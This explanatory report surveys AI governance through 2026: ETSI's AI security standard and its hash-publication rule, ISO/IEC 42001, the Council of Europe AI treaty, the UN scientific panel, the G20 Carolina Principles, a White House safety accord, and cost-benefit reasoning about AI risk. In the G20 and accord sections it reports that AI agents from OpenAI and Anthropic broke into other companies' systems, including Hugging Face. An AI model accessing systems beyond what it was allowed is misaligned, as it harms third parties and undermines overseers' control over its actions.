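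DSIT instead chose the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which companies, universities and government departments can join directly. ETSI has more than 900 members from over 60 countries (ETSI, 2026). DSIT said it chose ETSI because industry plays a key role there, the finished standards are free to access, and the process is usually fast. An ETSI committee can approve a "technical specification" by itself, whereas a full European standard also needs approval from national standards bodies.

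| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the code |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes it, lightly edited, as technical specification TS 104 223 |
| May 2025 | ETSI publishes a guide with examples |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies consider the text as a European standard |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts European standard EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard |

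ETSI (2025) announced the specification as a global first and did not mention the British code. After Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) observed that the two looked indistinguishable, ETSI acknowledged that it had based the specification on text written by DSIT and the NCSC. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), still refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code" in its definition of an end-user, but does not explain which code that is.

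Britain gained influence by arriving with a complete draft, because the other members mostly had to react to British wording. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the final stage brought in national standards bodies from more than 30 European countries. This gave the text a much wider reach than a British code could have had, but companies don't have to follow a standard just because their national body has adopted it.

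Any obligation to follow the standard has to come from outside it, such as from a hospital that requires its suppliers to meet it or an auditor who uses it as a checklist. A government can also write it into law, as Britain did with part of an earlier code on internet-connected devices such as cameras and speakers. DSIT's predecessor published that code in 2018, and ETSI turned it into a European standard in 2020. Three of its 13 guidelines have been compulsory under British law since April 2024, including one against universal default passwords. Some respondents wanted legal requirements for AI straight away, but DSIT decided to concentrate on the standard.

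### One requirement, from draft to audit

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models. Each contains more specific provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation can ignore a recommendation and still claim to follow the code.

The 2024 draft listed "cryptographic hashes or signatures" among the things developers should record in their documentation. A hash is a short string calculated from a file and used to identify it. Respondents pointed out that hashes are useful only if other people can see them. DSIT therefore wrote a separate provision that requires developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others, and changed "should" to "shall". ETSI kept the exact wording.

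The check has three steps:

1. The developer runs the finished model file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and publishes the string.
2. The customer downloads the file and applies the same formula.
3. If the two strings match, the customer has the file that the developer fingerprinted. If anyone has altered even one digit of the model, the strings will differ.

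ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains whether and how the provision applies to four kinds of system. A company that sells a fraud-detection model should give clients the hash along with the model. A developer of an open model should publish a hash for every version, on its own website and on the sites where people download the model. A developer that runs a large model for its customers can keep the hashes internal, unless another firm hosts the model. The provision does not apply to a company that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

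Two auditors who check the same file should get the same answer. But a matching hash does not show that the model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data before release, the poisoned model will still match its published hash. An attacker who takes over the developer's website could replace both the file and the hash. Publishing the hash in several places makes this harder. A digital signature, which requires a secret key, would give better protection, but the final provision does not mention signatures.

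Other requirements are much harder to audit. Developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, but the standard does not list the attacks or set a pass mark. Operators must also apply controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can do less. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that a specification for assessing compliance was still in development. Until auditors have it, two of them could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same company.

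### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European AI Act standards

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An organisation can pay an independent body to certify that it complies. To be certified, it needs a policy on AI, people responsible for carrying it out, assessments of risks and effects on people, and regular internal audits. The certifier examines records and interviews staff. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the companies with certificates.

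The certifier does not establish whether a model is safe. A company could carefully follow an orderly procedure for accepting risks and still release a model that helps people write malicious software. But the certificate can be useful to a customer, since it suggests that someone at the supplier is responsible for finding and correcting faults.

The standards for the EU's AI Act are supposed to cover the product itself. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that its product meets the corresponding parts of the Act.

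| Standard | What an assessor examines | What a company gains by complying |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security measures for an AI system, from design to disposal | Evidence for customers and auditors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certificate, if it passes an audit |
| CEN and CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Whether a high-risk system, and the way its provider manages quality, meets the law's requirements | A presumption of conformity, once the Official Journal lists the standard |

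CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. Their experts had to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements that would work for products as different as recruitment software and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were not ready.

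ETSI's standard does not fill this gap. ETSI says the standard can support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, especially for high-risk systems. But the standard mentions the Act only for information, and Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists "None" under related directives or regulations in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A company that follows the standard may find the Act easier to comply with, but does not gain a presumption of conformity.

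### Speed, industry influence and gaps in the science

ETSI was probably faster than CEN and CENELEC because it started with a finished draft and less depended on the result. Companies have more reason to argue over each sentence of a standard that determines whether they can sell a product. The ETSI standard's general wording also left less to argue about, but it is the main reason parts of the standard are hard to audit.

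General wording does last longer. One provision requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risks of granting them. This still applies well to AI agents, although companies have given agents much more to do since DSIT wrote it. In the latest Hiroshima reports, most organisations with agents described no such risk assessment, but a customer could insist on one by writing ETSI's provision into a contract.

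Critics worry that industry has too much influence over standards bodies. Committee work takes a lot of time, and a large company can afford to send more experts than a charity or a small country can. After concern about the influence of large foreign companies, the EU changed its law in 2022 so that only national standards bodies make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. But developers know their systems best, and few companies would adopt a voluntary standard they found impractical.

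After the consultation, DSIT made some parts of the British code stricter and others looser. It turned a recommendation to give users guidance on an AI system into a requirement. But it cut back detailed provisions on "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, after some respondents called them too prescriptive. Using independent security testers is now a recommendation ("should"), so a company can rely entirely on its own staff and still meet every requirement.

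The respondents who opposed the red-teaming provisions also objected on scientific grounds that no agreed international framework for such tests existed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had raised a similar problem in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), warning that limited knowledge of AI security could lead to ad hoc standards. A committee can require a company to publish a hash because cryptographers agree on how hashes work. But government institutes still get different scores when they test the same model for dangerous abilities, so a committee cannot usefully require a model to score below some level on those tests. The standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is to propose to the G20 will face the same difficulty if they cover such abilities.

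Audit results also go out of date, because a developer may retrain a model or change its instructions soon after the auditor leaves. ETSI (2026) accepts that a one-off audit is no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. In January 2026 it published a method for automated, continuous checks. These can quickly show that a published hash no longer matches the model in use, but someone still has to repeat the safety tests on the new version.

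## The Council of Europe treaty and the United Nations: binding law and universal membership

Governments at the Council of Europe went further than those at the OECD and wrote a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, that places legal duties on states. Governments at the United Nations instead created a new forum on AI where all 193 member states can speak, but the forum cannot make rules.

### Who negotiated the treaty

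The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents its member governments, decided in May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. A committee set up for this reported in December 2020 with two main options for a treaty. An ordinary convention would impose concrete duties and give rights to people and companies. A framework convention would set out broad principles and leave each government considerable freedom in applying them. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), the committee thought that more states would agree to be bound by a framework convention, and that it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

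The ministers chose the framework and set up another committee to negotiate it. Eleven non-member states took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the EU. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry also attended as observers.

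Governments settled the most contentious points without the observers, in confidential drafting sessions, and the governments' positions are still secret. Civil-society groups complained that the United States and other non-members had weakened the safeguards and kept the groups out of the drafting. The negotiators finished in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

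### What a party must do

A party is a state, or the EU, that has ratified the treaty and for which it has entered into force. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must:

- protect courts, elections and public debate against uses of AI that undermine them
- have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability
- give people enough information to contest decisions in which AI played a large part, and a way to complain to an authority
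- identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, require tests before first use
- assess whether to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty itself bans no use of AI. Most of its articles ask parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can keep its existing laws if they already meet the requirements. A country with good laws on discrimination and data protection might meet several duties on the day it joins. Under the explanatory report, administrative measures and non-binding guidance also count.

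Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. For example, a party could exempt an intelligence service's use of face recognition, but not a police force's use of the same software to investigate ordinary thefts. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

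Because of these exclusions, a developer's experiments on an unreleased frontier model would often fall outside the treaty, even though the developer could lose control of the model at that stage. The treaty is much more useful against familiar harms, such as a benefits office refusing claims because of a faulty AI system.

### How the duty on companies became weaker

Article 3 sets out whose activities the treaty covers. The drafts published in June 2022 and February 2023 covered AI activities whether "undertaken by public or private actors". The negotiators removed this direct coverage of companies in the July 2023 draft and did not restore it.

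Under the final article, parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the explanatory report, "voluntary measures" are one way to meet this duty. The treaty therefore fully covers a state hospital's system for ranking patients, but a private insurer's pricing system may be subject only to a voluntary code.

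Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies. The EU will do so through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to declare their approach, and any party can change its declaration later.

The negotiators most likely made the change so that more governments would accept the treaty, including the United States, which had no general AI law and signed on the first day. But Stoyanova points out that any one state's influence is hard to document because the talks were secret. Treaties also usually bind states rather than companies, and the European Convention on Human Rights similarly reaches companies indirectly. Even so, Stoyanova concludes from the drafts that the negotiators lowered the level of protection.

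### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

As of December 2026, the treaty is not in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. A three-month period then begins, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after that period ends.

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even if four more signatories had ratified in the last week of October, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February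 2027.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from European signatories outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

Even with a softer Article 3, six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the treaty have not signed it, including Australia and Mexico. China, India and Brazil did not take part in the talks. They could join once the treaty is in force, but only if every existing party agrees.

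### How parties would review compliance

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the same governments, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the treaty gives it no power to inspect or fine anyone. The OECD has a similar arrangement, in which officials report on how well their own countries have done.

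The treaty requires each party to have at least one independent body to oversee compliance at home, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. This duty is stronger than anything in the OECD Recommendation. An office with two staff and no right to see documents would not meet it.

The European Court of Human Rights may also give the treaty some force. The court's judgments are binding, and Stoyanova notes that it often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. It could therefore use the AI treaty's principles in a case about automated surveillance, for example. This would affect only the court's European members, not the United States or Japan.

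### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI, and governments discuss that evidence at the Dialogue.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly approved it on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The list included two people from the United States despite that country's opposition, according to IISD, a research institute that follows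 UN negotiations. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029.

The panel must publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory, so it can warn governments about dangers but cannot give developers orders. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist.

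The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The report covers seven subjects and warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The United Nations also said that governments are making major decisions based on conflicting evidence that may not reflect local conditions, a problem that is worse for countries with few researchers of their own.

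### The Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Companies, universities and civil-society groups can also speak.

The Dialogue lets countries that use AI but develop little of it raise concerns. Kenya, for instance, could tell American and Chinese officials at the same meeting that government institutes found AI safeguards to be weaker in Kiswahili, but it could not make either government act on the complaint.

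### What the main governments want

The United States was isolated in the vote on the panel. No EU country voted against the list or abstained, and neither did China. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and regretted that a vote had been held. According to the United Nations, the bloc wants "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

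The UN Security Council, unlike the Assembly, can adopt decisions that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a high-level meeting on AI for the 23rd. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) and *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) report the five permanent members' positions.

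| Permanent member | Position on 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks; states should write common rules within the UN |
| China | Development and security deserve equal weight; states should share in governing AI |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent; the full benefits depend on regulation |
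| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause; no international controls on AI |
| Russia | Humans must keep control of AI, but each state should decide how; talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus |

France spoke only for itself, but its position is consistent with the EU's decision to ratify the treaty. A binding Security Council decision is unlikely in the near future because the United States and Russia both oppose controls set above the national level, and either could veto them.

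Company leaders asked for more than some of the governments did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what frontier models can do. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, without which states could not combine their reports.

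In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also called for a new World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal appeals to developing countries that want access to AI as well as rules for it, and it would give China the influence that a host usually has. It is separate from the call for a new international body that others made in September 2026.

### Force, numbers and speed

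The table compares the treaty and the UN bodies with two of the earlier agreements.

| Agreement | Legal force | States | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | None | Seven, and the EU | About five months |
| OECD Recommendation | None, though adherents accept an expectation to do their best | 42 at adoption | One year |
| Framework Convention | Binding on parties once in force | 20 and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Five years to adoption, and not in force more than two years later |
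| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | All 193 can take part in the Dialogue | About ten months from the resolution to the panel's first report |

Making an agreement legally binding seems to have slowed governments more than involving many countries did. The UN has more than nine times as many members as the treaty has signatories, but it set up its panel and published a report while the treaty was still waiting for ratifications. This was possible partly because the panel only assesses evidence, so no parliament had to approve it.

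A binding treaty also achieves less when its wording is loose. The treaty legally requires parties to address the risks from private companies, but lets them do so with voluntary measures. The EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, places much more specific duties on companies.

### A few capable states or all of them

Supporters of a small club of states argue that an agreement needs only those that can build or control the most advanced systems. A smaller group can usually agree faster, and these states have the chips, companies and expert staff to check one another. In a 2024 essay, Amodei favoured a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in AI and then share the benefits with more countries in return for their support. JD Vance warned in Paris against partnering with authoritarian governments, which suggests a similar membership, although he wanted less regulation.

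A group limited to democracies would leave out China, whose companies release leading models that anyone can download. Including China would require it to agree with the United States on what to inspect. Lin (2026), in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, reports that Guterres wants "every nation at the same table" and also urged the leading AI states to talk more among themselves.

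One argument for universal membership is that AI could harm people in any country. Bengio told the Security Council that the risks of frontier AI are global and that no country can contain them alone. When the panel launched its report, Guterres said that if governments delay agreeing on common rules while AI keeps improving, they and the public will lose influence over what happens (United Nations, 2026). The Group of 77 also sees universal membership as a matter of fairness, because rules written without developing countries may neglect their access to the technology.

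Whether broad or narrow membership works better depends largely on the rule. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons needs almost every state to join, since someone can download a model and misuse it in a country that has no AI company. Inspecting an unreleased model mainly requires the cooperation of the government where its developer is based, and a UN majority cannot inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without that government's consent.

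## The 2026 G20 technology ministers' statement and the weighing of risk against growth

On 2 September 2026, three weeks before the Security Council debate on AI, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed a statement mostly about using new technology to raise productivity. They also adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a list of 24 aims for government policy. The American hosts wanted other countries to avoid new AI rules where possible. Later that month the White House, under pressure over accidents with AI agents, agreed a voluntary safety accord with leading American companies.

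The US Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the meeting. The Commerce Department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six subjects: innovation policy, AI for opportunity and prosperity, workforce skills, intellectual property, standards, and supply chains. Trade ministers discussed the last three, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The UK Department for Business and Trade published the statement in Britain.

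IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "all 20 countries agree". The G20 has 21 members, made up of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United States had kept South Africa out of earlier meetings in its G20 presidency, so Lutnick may have been counting the other 20 members.

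### What the ministers agreed

The principles follow a technology from the laboratory to everyday use. The first group concerns research funding. The second concerns bringing inventions to market and includes "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some of its rules. The third concerns regulation and adoption. The table summarises its main provisions on regulation, from the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026).

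| Subject | What governments aim to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Apply each sector's regulations to new technology "where appropriate" | Who deals with a technology that belongs to no sector |
| New rules | Limit them to novel matters that existing law cannot adequately address | What counts as novel |
| Standards | Prefer standards that set a result and let firms choose the method | How demanding the result should be |
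| Review | Update rules that no longer suit the technology in use | Whether to loosen or tighten them |
| Cost of delay | Consider the benefits people lose if they adopt a technology late or not at all | How to weigh those benefits against possible harm |

The preference for existing rules works well for many uses of AI. A medicines agency already knows what a misdiagnosis can do to a patient, and a banking regulator can order a lender to correct a credit-scoring system. A new AI regulator would have to learn about both medicine and banking, and might give companies instructions that conflict with those of the existing regulators.

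Relying on sector regulators works less well for general-purpose models, which no single regulator oversees. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which raised concern about how closely developers monitor their tests. Laws against computer intrusion may apply after such an event, but a medicines agency or a banking regulator would have had no reason to check the test beforehand. A government could reasonably call this a "novel" matter and write a new rule for it without departing from the principles.

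The ministers also called on members "to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while allowing for international discussions. Both texts repeatedly use terms such as "voluntary" and "where appropriate". The European Union can therefore keep its AI Act, and the United States can continue without an equivalent law, while both say they are following the principles.

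### Frontier risks are missing

Neither the G20 statement nor the Carolina Principles mentions frontier models, loss of control or help with weapons. The Carolina Principles do not mention AI by name, only "emerging technologies". In the G20 statement, the word "safety" appears once, in a sentence about using AI to compare test data between trading partners. The ministers referred to protecting people from risks but did not say which ones.

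The ministers preferred the words "secure" and "trustworthy", which they did not define. They also acknowledged the G20's 2019 AI principles, which include robustness and safety, but did not restate them. Their closest reference to the testing institutes' work was to encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI".

In the section on standards, the ministers affirmed that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. This is reasonable for translation tools, since customers soon notice bad translations. But customers are much less able to judge whether a model would help a stranger attack a water company, and the harm would fall on other people.

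The meeting's purpose may explain the omissions as much as disagreement about the risks does. Trade and technology ministers met to discuss innovation, while the same governments' finance ministers took a more cautious line that week in Asheville. The finance ministers supported investment in AI but also asked for responsible innovation, financial stability and stronger action against crime that uses technology, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told them that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to it. Finance ministries have a direct reason to take that risk seriously, because they would have to pay for a rescue if an attack closed several banks.

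### The American case, and why others agreed

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the meeting that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", Rozen and Whittington of Reuters reported. On this view, governments can apply to AI what they have learned from regulating earlier technologies. Kratsios attributed American progress in AI to flexible policies that encouraged private investment. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, added that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

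The United States also had a commercial interest, since nearly all the largest AI companies are American and lighter rules abroad would help them sell more. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Reuters that improvements in Chinese open-weight models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries using American technology. These interests help explain why the government pressed its argument about existing laws so hard, though they don't make the argument wrong.

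Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to set up new regulatory organisations for AI. Stan (2026), in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, calls this a procedural argument because it concerns who may write rules, not what the rules should be. Neither agreed text contains a promise not to set up such organisations. Stan also notes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that governments cite its language when they act at home. Ministries could now quote the principle on existing rules to oppose a new regulator, or the exception for novel matters to support one.

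The American government was advising other delegations against new institutions while still considering one itself. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reports that the White House had completed, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. Officials were also discussing an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. The Commerce Department and the science office were competing for influence over these decisions, although a White House spokesperson denied it.

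China sent its science minister, Yin Hejun, and a vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua. According to Yicai, Jiang supported open-source AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for international standards. The agreed texts do not mention the UN. China also wants a broadly supported global framework for governing AI, which is hard to reconcile with the American preference for separate national policies.

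China could accept the Chapel Hill statement because it did not have to give up any of this. The wording on sovereignty also suits a government that does not want foreigners judging its AI laws. China was willing to object to other texts that week. According to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026), it accepted only part of the finance ministers' statement because it disliked the passages on trade imbalances and debt.

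Before the meeting, Canada said it would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety", according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The European Union already had the AI Act. Phrases in the statement such as "risk-based approaches" and "consistent with applicable legal frameworks" leave room for both positions. Company leaders also disagreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI systems, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked them not to restrict open-weight models and Elon Musk criticised the EU's rules.

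Business groups were pleased with the result. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), an American group that campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, congratulated the hosts a week later and particularly welcomed the recognition that delaying innovation has downsides (C4IP, 2026). That is a fair point, since a hospital that waits two years for a better diagnostic tool will miss some illnesses the tool would have caught. But the ministers did not include a matching principle on the downsides of delaying a safeguard.

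### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord is one page long and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court or regulator can enforce it.

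The companies promised four layers of control. Zuckerberg's description, in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), suggests how these fit together:

1. The company sets up internal controls to detect problems with its systems.
2. Its own staff review the risks.
3. Outside auditors and evaluators examine the systems.
4. The board of directors independently reviews the auditors' reports.

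The auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies will also try to make sure that their products do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment responds to accidents in the previous months, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

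Intention is a useful standard for accidents like these, because no developer meant its agent to attack Hugging Face. It is a poor standard for misuse, because a model that writes working attack software whenever a customer asks may be doing what its designers intended. An auditor would need a separate limit on what the model may do for customers, such as the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul.

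Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Sacks took it as evidence that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The government has since added dates. Its AI task force met the signatories in early December, with SpaceX representing xAI (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they will learn much less about its systems if only its directors read the findings.

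Within a month, the United States went from advising other governments against new rules to asking its own companies for new controls. It still preferred voluntary measures. But it had some evidence from accidents when it acted, and a government that has to decide before an accident has less.

### How much growth is at stake

The G20 ministers gave no figure for the growth they expected. In one of the main official estimates, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth (growth in output per hour or per worker) over ten years in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Gains in several other G7 countries could be up to 50% smaller, because they have fewer jobs in industries such as finance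 and may adopt AI more slowly.

The range is wide because the economists had to combine several uncertain quantities. They started with studies of how much AI helps workers with particular tasks, then estimated how many tasks in the economy it can help with and how many firms will be using it in ten years. The low and high figures are based on different assumptions about adoption and what AI will be able to do. Over a decade, an extra 0.4 points a year makes productivity about 4% higher than it would otherwise have been, and 1.3 points makes it about 14% higher.

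Other estimates fall outside this range. When the British government published its AI plan in January 2025, it cited an International Monetary Fund estimate of up to 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated a gain of no more than 0.66% over the whole decade. His measure, total factor productivity, leaves out growth from extra investment, but the gap between the two estimates is still very large. AI has since become much more capable, so the lower estimates may prove too cautious.

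A minister who quotes "up to 1.5 points" is citing a favourable case, and a safety rule would not necessarily forfeit that much. In an invented example, a country produces 3 trillion a year and AI adds 0.4% to 1.3% to output each year. A rule that kept every firm a year behind would cost 12 to 39 billion a year. A safety test that delayed all progress by four weeks would cost about a thirteenth of that, or 0.9 to 3 billion. The real cost would probably be much lower, since firms could keep using the models they already had.

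The benefits lost to a rule therefore depend on what it delays and for how long. Banning the use of AI in hospitals would forfeit many of its benefits there, while requiring tests of a few frontier models would leave most firms' plans unchanged. The tests would cause even less delay if developers could run them while finishing other work.

### The evidence dilemma

Estimates of harm are much less certain than estimates of growth. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), an opinion piece on the OECD's website, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Officials face a risk when they can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, as an insurer can with house fires. They face uncertainty when they cannot reliably estimate one or both.

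Many dangers from advanced AI are uncertain in this sense. Governments know from tests that AI models can help with some cyber-attacks, but they do not know how many more attacks will follow across an economy or how much damage those attacks will do. There are few past cases to study, the models keep changing, and a model may behave differently in use than in a test.

Officials therefore face the "evidence dilemma" that the International AI Safety Report describes. An early rule may target a danger that turns out to be small, or a kind of model that soon disappears. But if officials wait for good evidence, it may come only from harm that has already happened.

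AI use also spreads while governments wait to act. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. A fault in a widely used model could therefore affect more than twice as many firms as in 2023. Systems also become harder to change once firms have rebuilt their work around them.

Delaying a decision helps only if someone uses the time to collect evidence. Developers know more about their own models than any ministry does, and they have little reason to publicise an accident that nobody else has noticed, so a government that simply waits may know only what companies have chosen to tell it. If it tests models and requires companies to report incidents during a year's delay, it should know considerably more at the end.

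### A calculation, and where it breaks down

Treasuries usually ask whether a measure's benefits exceed its costs. In this invented example, a government is considering a safety measure that would cost 200 million a year. The measure is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost 100 billion. The measure breaks even when:

yearly cost = reduction in the yearly chance of the disaster × size of the loss

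The required reduction is therefore 200 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If the measure lowers the chance of the disaster from 0.5% a year to 0.3%, it saves an average of 200 million a year and just pays for itself. If it also delays new products at a cost of 1 billion a year, the total cost is 1.2 billion and the required reduction rises to 1.2 percentage points.

The calculation depends on the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows, so two officials can both do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite conclusions. If one believes the chance is 0.01% a year, even a measure that removed the danger completely would save only 10 million a year on average, a twentieth of the basic cost. If the other believes the chance is 2% a year and that the measure would halve it, the average saving is 1 billion a year, five times the basic cost.

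It would take a very long time to learn from experience which official is right. The chance of ten years passing without a disaster is about 99.9% if the first is right and still about 82% if the second is. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence for the first view, even if the technology stayed the same, and it will change in that time.

The officials could average their two estimates, but that would give a careless judgement as much weight as a careful one. They would also need to estimate how well the measure works and how large the loss could be. If the loss could reach 1 trillion, the required reduction falls to 0.02 percentage points, and the result starts to depend on the worst case someone is willing to imagine.

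The calculation still helps show what someone has to believe to support a measure. In the example, anyone who thinks the annual chance of the disaster is below 0.2% should reject the measure on cost, however well it works. Supporters have to defend a higher probability or show that the loss would be larger. A parliamentary committee can question those claims more easily than a general statement that the government has balanced safety and innovation.

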